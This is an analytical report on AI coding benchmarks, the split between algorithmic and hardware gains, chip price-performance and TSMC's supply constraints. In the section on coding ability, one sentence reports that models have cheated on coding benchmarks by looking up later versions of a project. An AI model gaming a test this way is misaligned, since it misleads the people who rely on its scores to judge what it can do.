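Agent software can affect how well a model handles long jobs. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text, so older agent software summarised the work so far whenever the space filled up. Each summary could lose a detail, such as why an earlier fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, describes a different approach in Codex, now the name of OpenAI's agent software. The model keeps notes as it works and can search everything it can no longer see directly.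 OpenAI gives no figure for how much this improves results.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scores each model together with its agent software. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code both scored 62 on its coding index, compared with 55 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At its highest setting, Astra cost $7.09 per task. A rise in such an index can come from a better model, better agent software or more inference compute, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

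Which model scores higher can depend on the test conditions. On a benchmark called DeepSWE, Astra scored 4 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis's tests but 1.4 points higher in OpenAI's. Both found Astra about 20 points ahead of Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On another coding benchmark, OpenAI added an instruction, similar to the one it uses in Codex, asking Astra for clean code that follows the project's conventions.

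### The price of a given coding score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices to study the two drivers. They combined benchmark results with the prices companies charged for models between April 2024 and November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each benchmark on each model. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. On tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, this cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

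To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers made two adjustments. They divided out the fall in hardware prices, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year. They also looked separately at open-weight models, where competition should already keep prices close to cost because any company can download the models and sell access to them. After these adjustments, the remaining fall in price was about 3-fold a year.

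| Benchmark and models | Price records | Yearly fall in price | After hardware prices | 90% interval after hardware prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond), all | 53 | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7–8.1× |
| Science, open-weight | 35 | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Mathematics (AIME), all | 42 | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7–18.1× |
| Mathematics, open-weight | 30 | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4–7.9× |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified), all | 13 | 4.7× | 3.3× | 0.5–22.5× |

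The 3-fold figure rests on science and mathematics because Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues could not remove the effect of competition for code, where almost all the models with suitable SWE-bench results were closed. The 3.3-fold fall in price for software engineering looks similar, but it still includes that effect. About 2.8-fold would remain if competition lowered coding prices as much as it seems to have lowered prices in science, and only 1.3-fold if its effect was as large as in mathematics. The interval is so wide, as the researchers acknowledge, that the price of a given coding score might not have fallen at all.

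*The Price of Progress* also tested how much of the improvement in scores accompanied higher spending on inference. Among the 13 SWE-bench records, adjusting for the price of running the benchmark lowered the yearly improvement from 1.10 to 0.89 in log-odds, about a fifth. The same adjustment removed about half of the improvement on science questions. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making each use more expensive. The difference fits that explanation, but 13 records are too few to confirm it.

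Reaching an existing score for less money is catch-up progress. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model of the day on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger or reasoned for longer. A single run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars for some models.

None of these studies cleanly splits the gains in coding ability between algorithms and computing power. *The Price of Progress* makes the most direct attempt, but it covers the cost of running models and leaves out the compute used to train them.

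### Where coding ability stands

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on the software-engineering version of Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026. On the general index, Astra led 166 to 164. Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering is modest. On a benchmark where one model scores 50%, a model three points higher on the index should score about 65% if the benchmark separates models sharply, and about 56% if it doesn't.

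The reversal is weak evidence that coding ability depends on more than general capability. If compute raised all abilities equally, the model with the higher general score should also be better at code. Differences in training tasks or data could explain why it isn't, but the gap may be too small to need explaining.

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, though the results in its own table are mixed. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 57.9%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, and by a narrower margin on DeepSWE. On version 1.4 of the Artificial Analysis coding index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads with 68.1 to Astra's 67.0.

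Older benchmarks are a weak guide to how much these models have improved. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove tasks with vague instructions, overly specific tests or wrong grading, but Epoch AI labels this version flawed. Zhang and colleagues see problems with this whole type of benchmark, including the newer variant SWE-bench Pro. The projects are public, so models may have been trained on the code, and results also depend on each project's unwritten conventions and on the tools that the tester provides. Models have also cheated by looking up later versions of a project.

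*SWE-AGI* avoids some of these problems by using an unfamiliar language and hiding 90% of the tests. Its tasks are also much larger, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that each would take an experienced programmer weeks or months. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, completed 10. Both OpenAI models tested did much worse on the hardest group of tasks. As the programs grew, the agents spent more of their effort reading code than writing it.

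A model counts as completing a task only if it passes every hidden test. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 92% of the tests on the six easiest tasks but completed only two of those tasks.

The *SWE-AGI* results do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of weeks or months, because the task durations are estimates, whereas METR timed people on its tasks. The *SWE-AGI* tasks also have unusually complete instructions, and an agent can submit its work repeatedly and learn whether it passed, which few real projects allow.

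METR's own measurements are limited in a different way, because the strongest models now fail so few of its tasks that a small change in the results, or in the curve fitted to them, can change the estimated horizon by many hours. The 40% speed-up that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 comes from a period when the tasks still separated the models well, so it is better supported than any trend based on the newest models.

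## How much of past growth in computing power came from better chips

People use "hardware progress" to mean faster accelerators, more speed per dollar, or more accelerators, though buying more of them adds computing power without any advance in chip-making. Suppose a new chip is four times as fast as its predecessor and costs twice as much. Speed per chip has quadrupled, but price-performance has only doubled. A developer that replaces its old chips one for one gets four times the computing power for twice the money, so on a logarithmic scale half of the growth came from spending.

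*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 62% a year and their release prices rose 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose about 41% a year. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose faster, by 23% a year.

### What makes a chip faster

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a 1,000-fold rise over ten years in the peak speed at which a single Nvidia GPU can run AI models. The factors below come from his slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), and each factor's share of the rise is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

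| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 37% |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% |

A chip stores each number as a string of bits. Developers have found that AI models work well with shorter and shorter strings, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Halving the bits generally doubles the peak speed. The A100, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4, according to slides from a talk to the ACM, a computing society. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 8 would bring only a fourfold gain. Nvidia's factor of 16 is probably larger because the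 area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number's length.

Chips have become faster partly by using smaller number formats, but according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, these formats have little or no room left to shrink. Without the 16-fold gain from formats, Nvidia's 1,000-fold improvement would have been about 63-fold, or 51% a year instead of 100%.

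The second row of the table mostly reflects matrix units. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but an ordinary GPU core multiplies only one pair of numbers per clock cycle and adds the result to a running total. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units called tensor cores. The first version could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. A chip uses energy to fetch and schedule every instruction, so it wastes much less when one instruction does 64 steps.

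Finer manufacturing packs more transistors into the same area. Nvidia credits the move from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one with only a 2.5-fold gain. That figure may understate the importance of finer manufacturing, since designers also need the extra transistors to build larger matrix units.

Chip-making equipment limits the size of a single die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Nvidia's dies were approaching that limit, so in its 2024 Blackwell generation the company joined dies with a fast link that makes them work as one GPU. In later slides, published by the National Academies, Nvidia extends the comparison to a Blackwell chip, the B200, and puts the total gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, with a factor of 2 from die size. Doubling the silicon also makes a chip more expensive to produce, so it raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar.

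Skipping zeros doubles a chip's peak speed only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. Many models don't meet that condition, and Del Sozzo and colleagues leave the doubling out of their main figures.

Nvidia's list covers only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the best memory bandwidth among its data-centre GPUs more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Large training runs also need fast links between chips, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that the H100's dedicated links carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection inside a server.

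The 1,000-fold figure became known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares old chips' speed on long numbers with new chips' speed on short ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Estimates that use a single number format still differ. Epoch AI puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year but treats tensor cores as an additional gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores in their 62%, which makes sense for AI because most of a model's arithmetic runs on them.

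### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measured price-performance across the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. The data cover 24 kinds of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter $Q$, Epoch divided the total performance of the chips sold by their total price:

$$\text{performance per dollar}(Q) = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \, n_i(Q)}{\sum_i p_i \, n_i(Q)}$$

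Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold, $p_i$ is the price of one, and $\text{TPP}_i$ is its total processing performance. Dividing total performance by total spending weights each type of chip by its share of spending, so a good-value chip that few people buy has little effect on the average.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which give the same total. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of the numbers therefore doesn't increase its total processing performance.

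Comparing chips at the same numerical precision makes a large difference to the measured gain. According to Epoch's overview of AI chips, the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016, at six times the price. At 16 bits, though, the H100 is only about 47 times as fast, so it provides about 8 times as much computation per dollar. The 17-fold figure seems to compare 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the P100.

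Epoch found that price-performance grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled about every 1.7 years. Averages calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures show that the growth was very uneven. In the last column, an H100 at its 2025 price has a value of 1.

| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar |
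|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 (Q4) | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Mid-2024 (Q2) | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, the computing power buyers got per dollar rose only about 6% a year, because most of their money went on the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell chips. The fitted rate of 49% a year depends on where the period starts and ends, because the data include only one change of chip generation. The first and last quarters alone imply about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because it also gives weight to the long flat stretch and the steep climb that followed.

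Price-performance also improves when a chip's price falls. Epoch assumes that the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At those prices, adjusted for inflation, the same chip delivered 25% more performance per dollar in 2025.

Pricing also explains why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. Neither company sold these chips to outside customers, so Epoch used what each paid its manufacturing partners. That leaves out the designer's profit margin, which is large in Nvidia's prices. The two chips have only a modest effect on the overall trend because they made up just 5% of spending in late 2025. Without them, the average for that quarter falls from 2.32 to about 2.2.

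Epoch's longest comparison is between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, which is also about 49% a year.

But much of the GB300's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic. Its GPU has a peak of 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. That is a 3.1-fold increase, whereas other chips only double their speed when the number of bits is halved. Multiplying speed by the number of bits offsets a doubling, but not a 3.1-fold increase. Epoch's 200-fold figure fits the 4-bit peak much better than the 8-bit one, which would make the GB300 only a little over 100 times as fast as the P100. Rating the GB300 at 8 bits would cut its 37-fold gain in value to about 24-fold. It would also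 lower the late-2025 average from 2.3 to about 1.9, and growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 30% a year. Developers who train at 8 or 16 bits have therefore probably seen slower gains than the headline rate.

Older studies found slower growth too. Epoch's long-run figure is a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Its 2023 report put the doubling time at 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning, but it measured only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* still charts that measure.

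It isn't clear that chips now improve faster than they used to. Before adjusting for inflation, Epoch's recent rate is 45% a year, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. The 41% partly reflects the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in 2016.

### Dividing the growth of training compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, better value supplies

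$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 5} \approx 25\%$$

of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor is $5/1.49$, or about 3.4 a year, and comes from higher spending on chips, longer training runs and better use of the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, which fits well, since a run costs more when it uses more chips or occupies them for longer.

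Better price-performance accounted for between 17% and 37% of the growth in training compute, given the uncertainty in both growth rates. The lower figure comes from pairing the slowest estimate of price-performance growth with the fastest estimate of training compute growth, and the higher figure comes from the reverse.

The calculation also mixes a fivefold rate for frontier language models since 2020 with a price-performance rate for chips bought since 2023, many of them for running models rather than training them. Developers also keep using older chips. For Nvidia's designs since the V100, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so Blackwell's jump in value will reach training runs only gradually.

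The units also differ, because training compute is a count of operations regardless of how many bits each uses, while Epoch's price-performance measure adjusts for the number of bits. If frontier developers had switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training since 2020, their chips would perform twice as many operations per second for the same money, adding about 12% a year to training compute. The 25% figure leaves this gain out of the chips' contribution, and including it would raise their share to about 32%.

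Chip sales provide a check that avoids both mismatches. Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips grew about 16-fold after inflation, and performance per dollar grew about 2.5-fold, so better performance per dollar accounted for 25% of the growth in computing power sold. The share rises to about 41% if the period starts in late 2023, because this leaves out the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in both periods.

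Epoch AI has also split training compute directly, using the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 33% |

The 27% is close to the 25% from price-performance partly by coincidence, because speed per chip includes improvements that buyers paid for through higher prices, and the two figures cover different periods. The split also depends on which models are counted. Among the five largest models at any time, instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

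None of these splits shows how much computing power would have grown without better chips. Developers spent more partly because each dollar bought more, so they might have spent less if chips had stopped improving. In that case, the logarithmic share understates how much chips mattered. It can also understate their importance when electricity is limited, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can gain computing power only from chips that do more work per watt, however much its owner spends. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

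### Peak speed and speed in use

All these estimates of chip performance use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. Growth rates based on those speeds are right only if training runs always achieve the same share of the peak, which has become harder because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. In the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.4 years. The P100 could perform about 29 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. The H100 can perform about 300, so a program has to use each byte about 300 times to keep the chip fully busy.

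Training can often keep the chip's processors busy, because the chip applies the same parameters to many tokens at once. This is much harder when the model writes an answer for one user, because it produces one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes, so the chip performs only about one operation for every byte it reads and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip can reuse each parameter it fetches.

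Blackwell's realised gain in training per dollar seems to be smaller than its peak gain. IFP, an American policy institute, estimates that the previous generation of chips, which includes the H100, offers about 70% as much training per dollar as Blackwell, so Blackwell would offer about 1.4 times as much. In Epoch's peak figures for late 2025, the GB200 has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 has 2.33 times. Different price assumptions may explain some of the gap.

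Chip prices also leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, as Epoch AI notes. If those costs fall more slowly than the cost of chip performance, computing power per dollar grows more slowly for a finished data centre than for the chips alone.

Peak arithmetic may understate how much newer chips have helped coding agents. An agent repeatedly reads files and test results, adds them to a long context, and writes a short reply, so memory and communication matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. Newer chips may therefore have done more to make coding agents affordable than to speed up training.

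How well a chip runs such agents also depends on software. Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark whose results depend on how the system schedules requests, divides data among kinds of memory, and stores earlier calculations for reuse. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* likewise argues that peak specifications alone do not show how well a system serves a model, and its benchmarks test the chip together with the software it runs.

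Gains from better chips are also hard to separate from gains from better algorithms, because some chip features are useful only with new software. For example, Nvidia can build circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, but developers gain nothing from them until researchers learn to train models at that precision without losing accuracy. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use.

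Gains in utilisation can also be counted as either more compute or better algorithms. If engineers rewrite a program so that the same chips process more text, an analyst who calculates training compute from parameters and tokens will count the gain as more compute. An analyst who estimates it from the hardware and assumes a fixed utilisation will miss the extra operations, so the model's improvement will seem to come from a better algorithm.

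## Whether chip factories can supply the next few years of growth

Most past growth in computing power came from higher spending, but spending more only helps if factories can make more chips. Chip output is rising fast, though probably more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures imply that the total computing power of AI chips sold rose about 2.8-fold between late 2024 and late 2025, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

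One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most leading AI accelerators, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC publishes its revenue, investment budget and construction plans. Estimates of how many AI chips it can finish each month come mostly from unnamed suppliers and differ from one another.

### From silicon wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Machines in a factory called a fab build transistors and wiring on the wafer in hundreds of steps over several months. Each generation of this technology is called a process node. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a node from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and their successors use its 3-nanometre node, N3. TSMC's newest node in volume production is the 2-nanometre N2.

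Output at this step depends on the number of fabs and the tools inside them. TSMC can raise N3 output fairly quickly by converting 5-nanometre tools, but that leaves less capacity for older chips. A new fab takes longer. TSMC said in October 2026 that it would build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). A new node takes longer still. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a node, building capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years.

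Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a customer can't move a design to them quickly. The customer has to learn the other company's process, make test chips and wait for capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this takes about five years, though he has an interest in making the switch sound hard.

Accelerators also compete with other products for wafers. Coding agents add to the competition because they use ordinary processors (CPUs) to compile programs and run tests. Wei said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs in data centres, and that CPUs and accelerators use the same kinds of leading-edge technology. TSMC therefore has to divide its wafers between them.

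The accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make it by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically, so one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of staying intact, a 12-layer stack would work 89% of the time and a 16-layer stack 85%. The same companies make memory for phones and computers, and using more silicon for one kind leaves less for the other.

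Memory prices suggest a severe shortage. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's own was 67.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) reports that Apple's phones and laptops have already become more expensive as memory costs have risen. Such margins give memory makers a strong reason to expand, but they too need new fabs to do it.

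Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places the dies side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring called an interposer, which sits on a larger base. Without this step, a finished processor die can't be sold as an accelerator. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth".

Packages are also getting bigger. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, an area known as the reticle. TSMC already makes packages five times that size and is working on nine and fourteen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres, enough by area alone for 16 interposers at the current size, 9 at the next and 5 at the largest. The real numbers are lower because rectangles leave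 unused space at the edge of a round wafer. Each larger package holds more computing power, so total computing power need not fall, but TSMC could package many more wafers without producing many more accelerators. To control costs, it is also developing CoPoS, a packaging method that uses rectangular panels.

Three unconfirmed reports suggest how fast packaging capacity might grow. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays industry estimates from the research firm TrendForce. Asianet Newsable cites Taiwan's *China Times*, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk from July.

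| Report | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 | about 2.1× |
| *China Times*, in Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | 200,000 | about 1.5× |
| Chen | – | at least 200,000 | – |

The reports roughly agree about 2027, but they use different starting points, so the growth rate is uncertain. TSMC also needs its tools to arrive on time. Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. Tom's Hardware reports a wait of up to eight months for chipmaking tools, compared with three to six months before.

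Testing may also limit output. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and a chip from the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long as that predecessor. If it does take seven times as long, TSMC and its partners would need about twice as many test machines to test Rubin chips at the same rate as Blackwell chips.

Other companies could relieve part of the packaging shortage. Intel offers a rival packaging method, EMIB-T. Its chief executive said in July that orders were growing and that Intel was preparing to expand production for customers' 2027 products. Wei welcomed the competition because a customer who packages its chips at Intel may still buy the wafers from TSMC. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, agreed to make interposers for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production won't begin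 ramping up until the first half of 2028, and the interposer is only one part of the package.

Finished accelerators go into racks with processors, network switches and cooling. Foxconn, another Taiwanese company, is reportedly the main manufacturer of servers for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The flagship system is liquid-cooled and weighs nearly two tons, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Its six main kinds of chip are all new designs, so a problem with any of them could delay complete systems even when there are enough GPUs.

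Finally, the chips need a data centre with enough electricity. Cloud companies and data-centre developers build these, but they depend on utilities for grid connections, which can take years. Demand for electricity is growing quickly, even though leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the computing power in use triples in a year, electricity use still rises about 2.1-fold ($3/1.4$).

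TSMC's managers nevertheless think chips are scarcer than power. A Chinese summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that in January 2026 they said the large cloud companies had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck for AI. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and it said the results were good. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, because customers who can't power their chips would order fewer later. But it has published no details, so outsiders can't tell how much spare power the teams found.

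### TSMC's plans in October 2026

TSMC has repeatedly underestimated demand. In US dollar terms, it forecast 2026 revenue growth of more than 30% in April, then raised the forecast to slightly more than 40% in July and about 44% in October. Third-quarter profit was the highest in its history, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported, and 张's transcript gives quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion. Its fourth-quarter forecast implies growth of about 58% over a year earlier.

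TSMC (2026) also raised its investment budget for the year, from the $52–56 billion planned in January to $60–64 billion in July, and kept it there in October. Advanced process nodes take 70–80% of the budget. Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items together take another 10–20%, or roughly $6–13 billion.

Nearly 20 chip factories are under construction. TSMC plans to build 13 in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging over the next several years, and five or six abroad. The table gives the dates for its N3 expansion and newer nodes.

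| Site or node | What TSMC plans | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan | New N3 fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3, with equipment now going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan | Another N3 fab, announced in October | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| N2 family | More than double yearly capacity in 2027 | Since late 2025 |
| A14, the node after N2 | Trial production in 2027 | 2028 |

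TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once output reaches the planned level, but it is making an exception for N3. In April, Focus Taiwan reported plans for three new N3 fabs, and TSMC has since added a fourth and moved Arizona's schedule slightly earlier. TSMC's latest decision won't increase supply in 2027, when accelerator makers will have to rely on fabs already nearing completion, converted tools and more wafers from existing lines.

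Doubling N2 capacity, as TSMC has promised, would add less to the supply of AI chips than "doubling" suggests, because N2 supplied only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for N3, and phones will use part of the new capacity. A 44% increase in revenue also doesn't mean 44% more wafers, since newer chips sell at higher prices. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 22% in one quarter, faster than TSMC's total revenue.

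In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with its toolmakers well in advance. In October it was more cautious and acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply. TSMC executive Cliff Hou, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that by July the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. A toolmaker that planned for the original estimate would struggle to deliver that much on the same schedule.

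Packaging probably remained short after Wei's remark in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), citing supply-chain sources, reported in September that N3, N2 and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. In October Wei hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's packaging if Intel couldn't supply enough. That promise was meant to protect customers' product launches and doesn't show that TSMC has spare capacity.

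In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but gave no firm schedule. In October Wei said TSMC was evaluating Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-factory project. He insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

### The accelerators ahead

Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, combines the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU with four chips for networking and data handling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that it was in "full production". He said Nvidia redesigned all six chips together because AI models were growing tenfold a year and the number of tokens they generate was growing fivefold, too fast for improvements to one or two chips to keep up.

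Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin cuts the cost of inference to one-seventh of Blackwell's and needs 75% fewer GPUs to train mixture-of-experts models, which implies that one Rubin GPU does the work of four Blackwells in that training. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a 62% yearly rise in peak speed, which would bring only a 2.6-fold gain over two years. Nvidia may have picked a workload that suits the new system, since mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on fast links between chips. The fourfold figure is better read as a favourable case than as the average gain a developer will see.

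Reports in mid-2026 suggested that manufacturing problems could delay the Vera Rubin platform. Huang told reporters in Tokyo on 15 July that the claims were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Both sides could be partly right, because a chip can be in production while low yields, scarce memory or slow testing keep the number of finished systems below what customers ordered. Neither the phrase "full production" nor Huang's denial includes a figure for finished systems.

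Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, for 2028. Rubin Ultra was to combine four large GPU dies in one package instead of two. This design makes each accelerator faster but does not necessarily increase the total computing power TSMC can produce, because each package uses twice as many processor dies and more memory and interposer area. Tom's Hardware also expects Rubin and Rubin Ultra to put more pressure on packaging.

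Finer manufacturing will improve chips only modestly. TSMC says chips made with its A14 process will be 10–15% faster than N2 chips at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. Nvidia and its rivals will also need better designs and many more wafers to raise computing power severalfold.

Google and Amazon want some of the same wafers for their own accelerators. Chen's sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon was sending more AI chip designs to production and its chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more N3 capacity. Orders for Google's TPUs were also changing how TSMC divided its output. Companies with custom chips avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but they still face the shortage because their chips also need N3 wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced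 packaging.

### Chip output against the training trend

Sales figures show how fast the supply of computing power has grown. One can estimate its growth over the coming years by multiplying the growth in the number of packaged wafers by the growth in computing power per packaged wafer. The table combines Epoch AI's sales data with two rough projections.

| Basis | Growth in computing power supplied, per year |
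|---|---|
| AI chips sold, early 2023 to late 2025 | 3.8× |
| AI chips sold, late 2023 to late 2025 | 3.2× |
| AI chips sold, late 2024 to late 2025 | 2.8× |
| Packaging reports for 2027 | 2.5–3.5× |
| TSMC's January forecast of AI revenue | about 2.3× |

The packaging projection multiplies wafer growth of 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold by the 62% yearly rise in speed per chip. The result is on the high side, because part of the past rise in speed came from larger chips, which take up more of each wafer. The last row combines TSMC's forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year for five years with the assumption that performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year. That projection is probably too low, because Wei said in July that growth was now stronger than the forecast, though he declined to give a new number.

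All the estimates are below the fivefold growth of frontier training runs, and all but the first are well below fourfold. Rating the newest Blackwell chips on 8-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic would lower the most recent sales figure from 2.8-fold to about 2.3-fold.

Training runs can still grow faster than the supply of chips for a time, because each run uses only a small part of it. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. About 145,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do that in 100 days. By Epoch's figures, companies bought AI chips equal to about 3.2 million H100s in the second quarter of 2025 alone, just before xAI released the model. Grok 4's training therefore needed the equivalent of about 4.5% of that quarter's sales.

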